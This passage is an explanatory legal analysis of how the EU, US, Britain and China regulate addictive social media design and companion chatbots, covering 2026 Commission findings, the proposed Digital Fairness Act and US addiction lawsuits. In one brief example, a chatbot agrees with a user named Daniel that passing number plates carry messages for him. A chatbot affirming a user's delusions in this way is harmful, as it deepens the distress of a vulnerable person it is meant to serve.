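Articles 34 and 35 have the widest reach. A systemic risk is a society-wide risk that the largest platforms must assess and reduce. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, it may come from "the design or functioning of their service" or from the way people use it. The Act lists four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression
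- damage to public debate, elections or public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's physical and mental wellbeing

For most of the systemic risks listed in the Digital Services Act, a foreseeable negative effect is enough to qualify. For adults' wellbeing, the Act refers to "serious negative consequences", so a feed that slightly lowered adults' mood would probably not qualify.

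A platform must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. In 2024 TikTok introduced a rewards programme in France and Spain that gave people points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching and liking videos. The Commission accused TikTok of launching it without assessing the risks first, and TikTok agreed to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

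Article 35 then requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as changing the interface or the recommendation system. Independent auditors check each platform's compliance every year.

This approach makes some harms much easier to deal with. In the case of Ella, the 14-year-old whose feed filled with dieting videos, the Commission would have to show that long runs of such videos posed a foreseeable risk to minors and that the company had not properly assessed or reduced it. It would not have to prove that the app made her skip lunch. The company must investigate the risk even if nobody has warned it, so it has less to gain by stopping its researchers from looking.

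Chatbots fit less easily into the categories of the Digital Services Act. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and private conversations with a chatbot are not spread to the public. A chatbot that searches the web could qualify as a search engine, but many companion apps do not search the web, and most are too small for Article 34 to apply.

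### The findings against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*. It objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission argues that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. It accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

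The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendation system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means.

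The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) followed on 10 July, with similar reasoning. The Commission alleges that Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. Some of Meta's time limits are on by default for teenagers, who can still dismiss them. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". The last demand goes further than the others because it concerns what the system optimises as well as the features that keep people scrolling.

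The third set of findings, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (6 November 2026), concerns the "rabbit hole effect". The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, which the Commission says can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to the full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system treats repeated watching of weight-loss videos as a positive sign of interest, almost exactly as in Ella's case.

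According to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026), TikTok had noticed some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission found that it had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. An official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model". TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

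The Commission uses "rabbit hole" to mean a long run of similar videos, even if they do not become more extreme. This definition helps its case because audits of TikTok have found narrow feeds, and a narrow feed is enough if the subject is dangerous for the viewer.

These findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Meta's maximum fine at $12 billion.

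By early November 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision in any of the three cases. In its case against X, it took about 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a decision. At that pace, the decisions on TikTok and Meta would come between July 2027 and April 2028, and appeals could add years.

### Whether the law is clear enough

Julian Morgan doubts that the findings would survive an appeal. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), he argues that a public authority may punish a company only if the company could have known from the rule what it had to do. Articles 34 and 35 do not define addictive design, and they mention neither autoplay nor infinite scroll. The Commission could have used guidelines on systemic risk to explain what it expected on addictive design, as it did in guidelines on the protection of minors, but it has not. Morgan expects Meta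 to say that it could not have known from the Act that autoplay had to be off by default.

This objection is stronger against the changes the Commission wants than against its complaints about risk assessment. A company may reasonably wonder whether the law requires it to remove infinite scroll, but it is much less plausible that a company assessing the risk of compulsive use could not have known to check how long children used its app at night. The Act's preamble also mentions interfaces that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", so companies had some warning.

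Morgan suspects the Commission's real aim is to negotiate. Preliminary findings give a company a specific list of changes, and the company may prefer offering a redesign to spending years in court. TikTok's rewards programme ended in a similar way. A settlement could help users sooner than a judgment, but most of the bargaining would happen in private, and other companies would still not know what the law required of them.

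The Act does not define wellbeing either. In *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Baranowska and Malgieri suggest assessing how much attention a service captures together with whether this damages people's autonomy, health or social life. Attention capture would be judged by how much time people spend, whether they lose track of it, and how intense the content and their reactions are. Under this test, an authority could act against a design that predictably undermines people's control without diagnosing anyone as an addict. It would still need to decide how much lost sleep or time was too much, because the proposal sets no threshold.

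Vague duties can cover features invented after a law is written, which a 2022 list of forbidden features would have missed. But they also let a company write a long risk report that describes its existing tools and concludes that they are adequate. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the November findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Those platforms have only accusations to guide them until a court rules.

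### Crisis powers

Article 36 allows the Commission, on the Board's recommendation, to require the largest platforms to act in a crisis, which means extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Each platform then has to assess whether its service is contributing significantly to the threat, choose measures to limit that contribution, and report on them. The measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them for up to three more.

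The Commission must publish its decision, so outsiders would know more than they did about Facebook's emergency measures in 2020. The platform still chooses the measures, which makes it harder for officials to use a crisis to suppress particular opinions.

The Article 36 procedure is too slow for most cascades. A crowd attacked the hostel two hours after the mistaken post about a stabbing, before any board could have met, and a riot in one small town would hardly threaten a significant part of the EU. A bank run might not qualify either, because the definition of a crisis does not mention financial stability. The procedure is better suited to a pandemic or a war, when rumours keep coming for weeks.

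A platform can slow a two-hour rumour only with friction that is already in place, such as a prompt or a forwarding limit. The Commission could demand such measures under Article 35 as a reasonable way to reduce risks to public security. The Act requires platforms to consider how quickly illegal content and content that breaks their own rules can spread, but an honest mistake about a stabbing may be neither. The general duty to assess risks to public security could still cover it, although none of the three sets of findings concerns this kind of harm.

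### When a business practice is unfair

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any business that deals with consumers, whatever its size. Besides banning a list of specific practices, and misleading or aggressive ones in general, it contains a broad test. A practice is unfair if it meets two conditions:

1. It falls short of professional diligence, the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest business.
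2. It materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer.

The second condition works like the AI Act's test of material distortion, except that the practice must affect a "transactional decision". Courts and authorities can order a business to stop the practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss.

These rules are difficult to apply to Ruth, who was new to her city and whose video app learned that upsetting videos kept her watching. The company might have fallen short of professional diligence if it never checked why such videos held people's attention, and Ruth could not make an informed decision about a pattern she knew nothing about. But she bought nothing, so the company could argue that watching for 15 minutes longer than she otherwise would have was not a transactional decision.

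Another problem is that the Directive compares her with the average consumer unless she belongs to a group that is vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". A lonely adult of ordinary good sense does not obviously belong to such a group.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Directive. The Commission argues that the old rules date from before businesses competed for attention and personalised their services. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still change or reject the proposal. If adopted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

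Article 3(3) would settle the argument about Ruth's 15 minutes, because it states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of how the existing law had come to be interpreted. The provision matters for feeds because the harm they do usually begins when people stay longer and seldom involves a purchase.

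Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface and close the gap left by Article 25. The word "likely" makes the probable effect the test, so a shop owner whose testing software had installed a dark pattern could not use a lack of harmful intent as a defence.

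A list would ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list through delegated acts, rules it makes under powers granted by a law, so it could respond to new tricks without waiting for a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and want it to cover the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far the Commission may extend outright bans without the legislature.

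Article 17 deals with addictive features and names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for unbroken streaks of use, and certain interactions with AI, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. Article 17 could apply to a companion app that is too small or too private to fall under the Digital Services Act.

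The proposal also changes the description of vulnerable consumers to include people affected by a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgement. Sibony and colleagues approve, because anyone can become vulnerable through personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that being vulnerable "is no longer enough". Both readings are fair, because Ruth's loneliness could now count, but somebody would have to show that it was serious enough to impair her judgement.

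The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread breaches. For other cross-border cases, national maximum fines would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

Several protections for children depend on a business knowing that a user is a child. The proposal does not require businesses to collect extra data to find out, and it leaves age checks to another proposal, the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission presented in September 2026. If the KIDS Act fails or changes, a company could more easily say that it did not know Ella was 14.

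### Off switches and defaults

Critics most often complain that these rules leave too much to the user. The Commission considered requiring all businesses to turn attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, and notes that 58% of those who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation wanted such features to be opt-in.

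When a rule lets users choose a setting, the default matters because many people never change it. Suppose autoplay keeps 100 users watching for longer than they would like. The rule helps 15 of them if autoplay starts on and 15 switch it off, but it helps 60 if autoplay starts off and 40 switch it on.

An off switch for features such as autoplay is better than a reminder to take a break. Someone can turn off autoplay on a Sunday morning, when they can reflect, while a reminder arrives at midnight, when they are acting on impulse and can dismiss it with a tap. In one experiment, Americans chose to limit their future use when offered the chance. But the switch has to be easy to find and stay off, and a company that earns more the longer people use its platform has little reason to ensure either.

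The Commission's position is awkward because in July it told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, but in November it decided against requiring this of all businesses. Meta may cite the November decision in its defence. The Commission can reply that it has specific evidence about two very large services, and that a rule for every business in Europe needs a stronger justification. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report from the regulation think tank CERRE, had similarly urged the Commission to balance consumer protection against competitiveness.

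In their policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace addictive design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement, and call for a ban on the worst practices. Regulators also have options between requiring an off switch and imposing a ban. Baranowska and Malgieri suggest that a company using autoplay or infinite scroll should have to show that it has dealt with the risks, and that combining several such features could trigger a ban. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the data. The ban might also cover a recipe site that used both features, unless the rule exempted services that people rarely use compulsively.

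### Public harm and free speech

Consumer law protects people as individual consumers, so it does little about harm to the public. For example, a ranking system that rewards politicians for insulting one another does not lead users into a purchase, and many users enjoy the insults. The Digital Services Act covers damage to public debate and elections, but the three sets of findings all concern users' health. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) also gave particular attention to minors in its second report on systemic risks. Morgan worries that this emphasis on addiction leaves out disinformation and the distortion of politics. One reason for the emphasis may be that a platform has records of how long a child stayed up, but no comparable record of how far its feed has coarsened an election.

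Rules on public debate also carry a greater risk to free speech. A platform that faces a fine of several billion euros may decide it is safest to show fewer posts about contentious subjects. The rabbit-hole findings create a milder version of the same risk, because they list sadness, isolation and body image as troubling subjects. If TikTok demoted every video about depression, it would hide videos in which people describe their recovery along with videos that make viewers feel worse.

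The Act offers some protection for freedom of expression, since platforms must treat damage to it as a systemic risk in its own right and consider fundamental rights when they choose their measures. The effect on expression also depends on the measure. Turning off autoplay affects a cookery video and a political speech equally. Limiting how many dieting videos appear in a row targets a particular subject, but users can still find every video by searching for it.

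## Liability and design laws in the United States, Britain and China

Under EU law, regulators can act against a risky feed before anyone proves an injury. The United States has no federal equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so most of the pressure on companies comes from people, school districts and states that sue over harm they say has already happened. They rely mainly on old laws about carelessness, unsafe products and unfair business practices, many of which apply even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone.

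### Suing without proving intent

Most of the individual lawsuits allege negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing (the plaintiff) has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the company owed her reasonable care.
2. Breach: it took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. Causation: this failure helped to cause her harm.
4. Damage: she suffered harm that the law recognises, such as an illness.

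Suppose Ella, the 14-year-old whose feed filled with dieting videos, developed an eating disorder and sued in California. Her lawyers would argue that a careful company would have foreseen the danger of showing teenagers 120 such videos a day. They would not have to show that anyone wanted her to stop eating or knew that she existed. Causation would be harder to prove because the company could blame other influences, but in California the feed has to be a "substantial factor", not the only cause.

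A manufacturer can lose a defective-design claim even if it was careful, because the claim concerns the product itself. Under one of California's tests, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account the cost of a safer design. Courts disagree about whether an app is a product. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees thousands of cases in the California state courts, dismissed the product claims but let negligence claims proceed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees a similar group in federal court, allowed some of the product claims.

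Courts can add punitive damages to ordinary compensation to punish the defendant and deter others, but these require worse conduct than compensation does. In California the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, though malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company can therefore owe punitive damages for ignoring a danger it knew about, which is close to recklessness, even if it did not intend to hurt anyone.

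### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of these cases to reach a jury began in Los Angeles in January 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified only as Kaley, or K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had made her mental health worse. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were also defendants but settled before the trial.

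Kaley's lawyers sued over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the algorithms that promoted content, not over any particular video or photograph. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), they argued that features such as autoplay could make people use the apps for longer and less intentionally.

The lawyers cited internal documents to show what the companies knew. In one exchange, Instagram employees compared the app to a drug and themselves to pushers. In emails from 2014 and 2015, Mark Zuckerberg set targets for increasing the time people spent on Meta's apps. He testified that the company had since moved away from such targets. The employees' exchange was a joke between colleagues, which makes it weak evidence of company policy. The emails are better evidence that Meta wanted people to use its apps for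 longer, but they do not show that it wanted anyone to become ill.

California Insider reports that executives from both companies denied designing their products to be addictive and said they did not believe clinical social media addiction exists. Social media addiction has no agreed definition, which made it easier for the defence to argue that something else had caused Kaley's problems.

On 25 March the jury found against Meta and YouTube by ten votes to two (a civil verdict in California needs nine). It found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the jurors also found that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30%.

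Meta's share, $4.2 million, is about what it earned every 11 minutes in 2025. The award matters more as a guide to what other claims might be worth. If each of the more than 3,000 cases in the same California proceeding led to the same award, the companies would owe over $18 billion.

Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused on 9 June. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from one of Kaley's law firms, quotes Kuhl's finding that Meta's operation of Instagram involved "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. At this stage, a judge mainly considers whether the evidence could support the jury's conclusion, so the ruling does not show that Kuhl would have reached the same one herself.

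Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube did so on 13 July. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). This fairly describes the research on adolescents, but a factor can be substantial without being the only one. The jury also heard evidence about one person, whose history could differ greatly from the average. YouTube argued at trial that it is a video service, not social media. Both companies also say the case should have failed on legal grounds, regardless of the facts.

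### Other verdicts and settlements in 2026

Only one other verdict attracted comparable attention. New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about the safety of its platforms, and on 24 March a jury found 75,000 breaches of the state's Unfair Practices Act. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, Meta owed $375 million.

A judge then considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public health. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the company's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm. He also ordered it to limit minors in the state to 90 hours of use a month, display warnings and hide like counts on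 minors' accounts by default. Meta said it would appeal.

Most of the other cases have settled, as the table shows.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Kentucky school district against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube | Settled in May for about $27 million |
| Boy of 15 from Florida against the same four companies | Three settled; he dropped his claim against Meta in July without payment |
| 47 states and several territories against Meta | Settled in August for up to $17.1 billion |
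| Alabama against TikTok | Settled in September for at least $100 million |
| Two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna, against the same four companies | All had settled by 2 November, on confidential terms |

The August settlement came a week into a federal trial. It requires Facebook and Instagram, by default, to limit users under 18 to two hours a day in total and shut them out between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also offer teenagers a feed that is not personalised. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that individuals and schools can still sue. The judge entered the settlement as a court order the same day, according to the Daily Journal.

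EPIC, a privacy group, calls the settlement's new commitments an improvement but points out that teenagers or their parents must switch to the chronological feed and turn off autoplay themselves. The settlement therefore sets strong default limits on how long teenagers can use the apps but leaves the default ranking much as it was.

Settlements are weak evidence of whether the claims were sound. In Bansal (2026), *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson says the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but are settling even cases they might win because one hostile jury could award an enormous sum. Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate the value of the rest. Each settlement deprives the remaining parties of the information such a trial was supposed to provide. The next school-district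 test case, brought by Tucson in Arizona, is due in early 2027.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

American platforms have two defences that a car manufacturer does not. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, which says that an online service must not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The victim of a libellous reader's letter can sue the newspaper that prints it, but if the same letter appears as a Facebook post, the victim can normally sue only the person who wrote it.

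The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference, including laws and court judgments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed by its own standards for what belongs there. But the Court said it was not deciding whether this also holds when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour, without regard to any such standards. A feed that ranks purely by predicted engagement may be close to that case.

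The Section 230 and First Amendment defences conflict, because Section 230 covers other people's information, while the First Amendment argument treats the feed as the company's own expression. In 2024 a federal appeals court used this conflict against TikTok, which had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it. The court reasoned that if the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, Section 230 did not protect it. In 2025 another federal appeals court took the opposite view, holding that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

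Section 230 is less useful to chatbot companies, because the chatbot, not another user, writes the replies. Courts have not settled whether those replies are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. That case later settled too. Daniel, whose chatbot agreed that passing number plates contained messages for him, might therefore face fewer legal obstacles than Ella.

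### Separating design from content

Courts have dealt with these defences mainly by distinguishing a platform's design from the content it carries. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an important early example, the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed car crash argued that a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed because Snap could have removed the filter without monitoring or changing anything its users posted.

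Kaley's lawyers used the same approach. Kuhl ruled that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and noted that the jury was repeatedly told not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The New Mexico Department of Justice says it also chose not to sue Meta as a publisher.

Judges have treated similar design features differently, however. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers assessed the federal plaintiffs' complaints feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and filters that alter people's appearance, but held that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds, engagement-maximising algorithms and the lack of default time limits. She later let plaintiffs argue that companies should have warned users about such features. Kaley's jury could consider endless scrolling. In New Mexico, Biedscheid imposed a time limit but refused to order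 changes to infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because these features directly affect how content appears (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

One way to test a claim that a feature's design caused harm is to imagine the same feature with different posts. Autoplay could keep a child awake until two in the morning with cookery videos as easily as with dieting videos, so lost sleep looks like a result of the design. Ella's eating disorder seems to have depended on the content of the posts, because she would probably have kept eating lunch if the same software had filled her feed with cookery videos.

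Meta makes a broader version of this argument. It says that Kaley's addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. The argument has some merit, since nobody would scroll for hours through an endless feed with no content. But almost every feature of a social media app needs content to have any effect, so accepting the argument in full would leave very few designs open to challenge.

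A personalised feed is the hardest case because its design consists largely of choosing content. A rule that no subject may fill more than a quarter of a teenager's feed would apply equally to dieting and football, and a company could follow it without judging any post. A rule against showing teenagers many dieting videos would probably have helped Ella more, but it would be much more vulnerable to both defences because it singles out a subject.

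Meta says the plaintiffs' theory "attempts to improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Appeal courts will have to decide whether it does. But in August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed the companies' appeal in the federal cases because it came too early, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

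### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It has separate tests for unfairness and deception, and neither requires intent.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company told parents that its time limit worked, but children could dismiss it with a tap, the claim could be deceptive even if the marketing department believed it.

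A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the harm. Under FTC policy since 1980, a small injury to many people can be substantial, which would fit many harms from feeds. But under the same policy, emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

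That is a problem for Ruth, the newcomer whose video app learned that upsetting videos kept her watching. Her low mood might not count as an injury, though Ella's illness would be a clearer case. The company would also say that Ruth could avoid the harm by closing the app, although she could hardly guard against a pattern she didn't know about.

The FTC can usually seek civil penalties only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, so a first offence may lead to little more than an order to stop. In September 2025 it demanded information from seven companies about how they test companion chatbots and make money from them, including from user engagement. Such an inquiry can inform later action, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

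### State laws on feeds and chatbots

In 2024, California and New York tried to regulate personalised feeds directly by passing laws that forbid companies to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. In both laws, the term roughly means a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. Nobody has to show that the feed is addictive or that its designers wanted it to be.

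This definition avoids arguments about intent and causation, but it covers helpful personalisation as well as harmful. Like the EU's rule on feeds without profiling, it also allows feeds that promote whatever is most popular overall.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of California's law in place but blocked a requirement to hide like counts. It also held that a trade association could not argue on its members' behalf that the limits on feeds violated their rights, because that depended on how each company's algorithm worked. Two months later Meta brought its own case, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), against what it calls the "personalized feeds restrictions". California's law applies at first only where a company knows that a user is a minor, but from January 2027 it is due to require companies to establish users' ages. New York's law takes effect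 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules, which her office proposed in September 2025.

Both states also regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires such a procedure. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a breach of California's law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

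An early draft of the California law would have required companies to take steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards that encourage heavier use. Legislators removed this provision, the one most relevant to engagement optimisation. The remaining rules would have done little to help Daniel, who knew he was talking to a machine and did not mention suicide.

### Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires companies to assess and reduce risks to children. The assessment must cover features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay. Since July 2025, codes from Ofcom, the regulator, have told services with risky recommendation systems to keep content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and does not have to prove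 intent.

British law starts with the content that American plaintiffs carefully avoid mentioning. The law could help Ella if her videos encouraged disordered eating, though ordinary dieting videos might not qualify. A similar American law would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

The Act offers much less protection against the kind of rumour that led a crowd to attack a hostel. In 2024 false claims about the killer of three girls in Southport helped to provoke riots across England. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2025 that the Act, even if fully in force, would have made little difference to the spread of those claims.

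China regulates recommendation algorithms more directly. Rules in force since March 2022 forbid those that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must also let people switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to profile them. Unlike the American state laws, these rules protect adults as well as children. They also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, which gives officials power over what people read.

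In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The rules would require companies to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide. They would also bar companies from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. That last rule comes close to an intent test, since a company could reply that its only goal was user satisfaction and that dependence was a side effect. This defence would not work against the two-hour reminder, which applies whatever the company intended.

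### Harms that lawsuits reach poorly

A plaintiff in an ordinary civil case has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, which is difficult when the harm is visible only in statistics. In the earlier example, a feed raises eating disorders from 100 to 110 in every 100,000 teenagers, so the chance that it caused any one case is only about 9%. With no other evidence, all 110 teenagers would lose in court, including the ten it harmed. The feed would have to more than double the rate for statistics alone to meet this standard. A detailed record of what a plaintiff watched and when she became ill, which Ella might have, could strengthen her case.

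Harm can also be too small to sue over. If ten million people each lost an evening they valued at $5, the total would be $50 million, but no lawyer would take a case worth $5. A class action can combine many small claims, but the members must have enough in common, which is harder to show when personalised feeds give each of them a different history. Negligence law rarely compensates people for a bad mood that never becomes an illness.

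Identifiable victims may still be unable to get compensation. The two hostel residents injured by the crowd could easily show damage, but they were hurt because of what the post said, so Section 230 would probably defeat a claim against the platform in an American court. The resident who wrote the post may have no money to compensate them.

Public nuisance claims can address some collective harms because a state can sue for damage to the community without tracing each injury. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, compares the New Mexico ruling to cases against polluters and makers of lead paint. School districts have used the same theory, along with negligence, to claim the cost of dealing with pupils they say are addicted to social media (Calvert 2026, *Public Schools and Social Media Addiction*). These cases concern young people's health and safety, which officials can partly measure. A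 state that sued over angrier politics would have to persuade a court that it knew what level of anger was appropriate, and the First Amendment would make that very difficult.

A lawsuit also binds only the companies in it. Biedscheid gave this as another reason for leaving infinite scroll and autoplay alone, because changing them only on Meta's platforms could put Meta at an unreasonable disadvantage to its competitors. He thought legislators or regulators should deal with such features. The August settlement tries to address this problem by making part of Meta's payment conditional. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta will pay about 30% of the total only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar protections and make matching payments. If they do, Meta's default limit for teenagers will fall from two hours a day to one.
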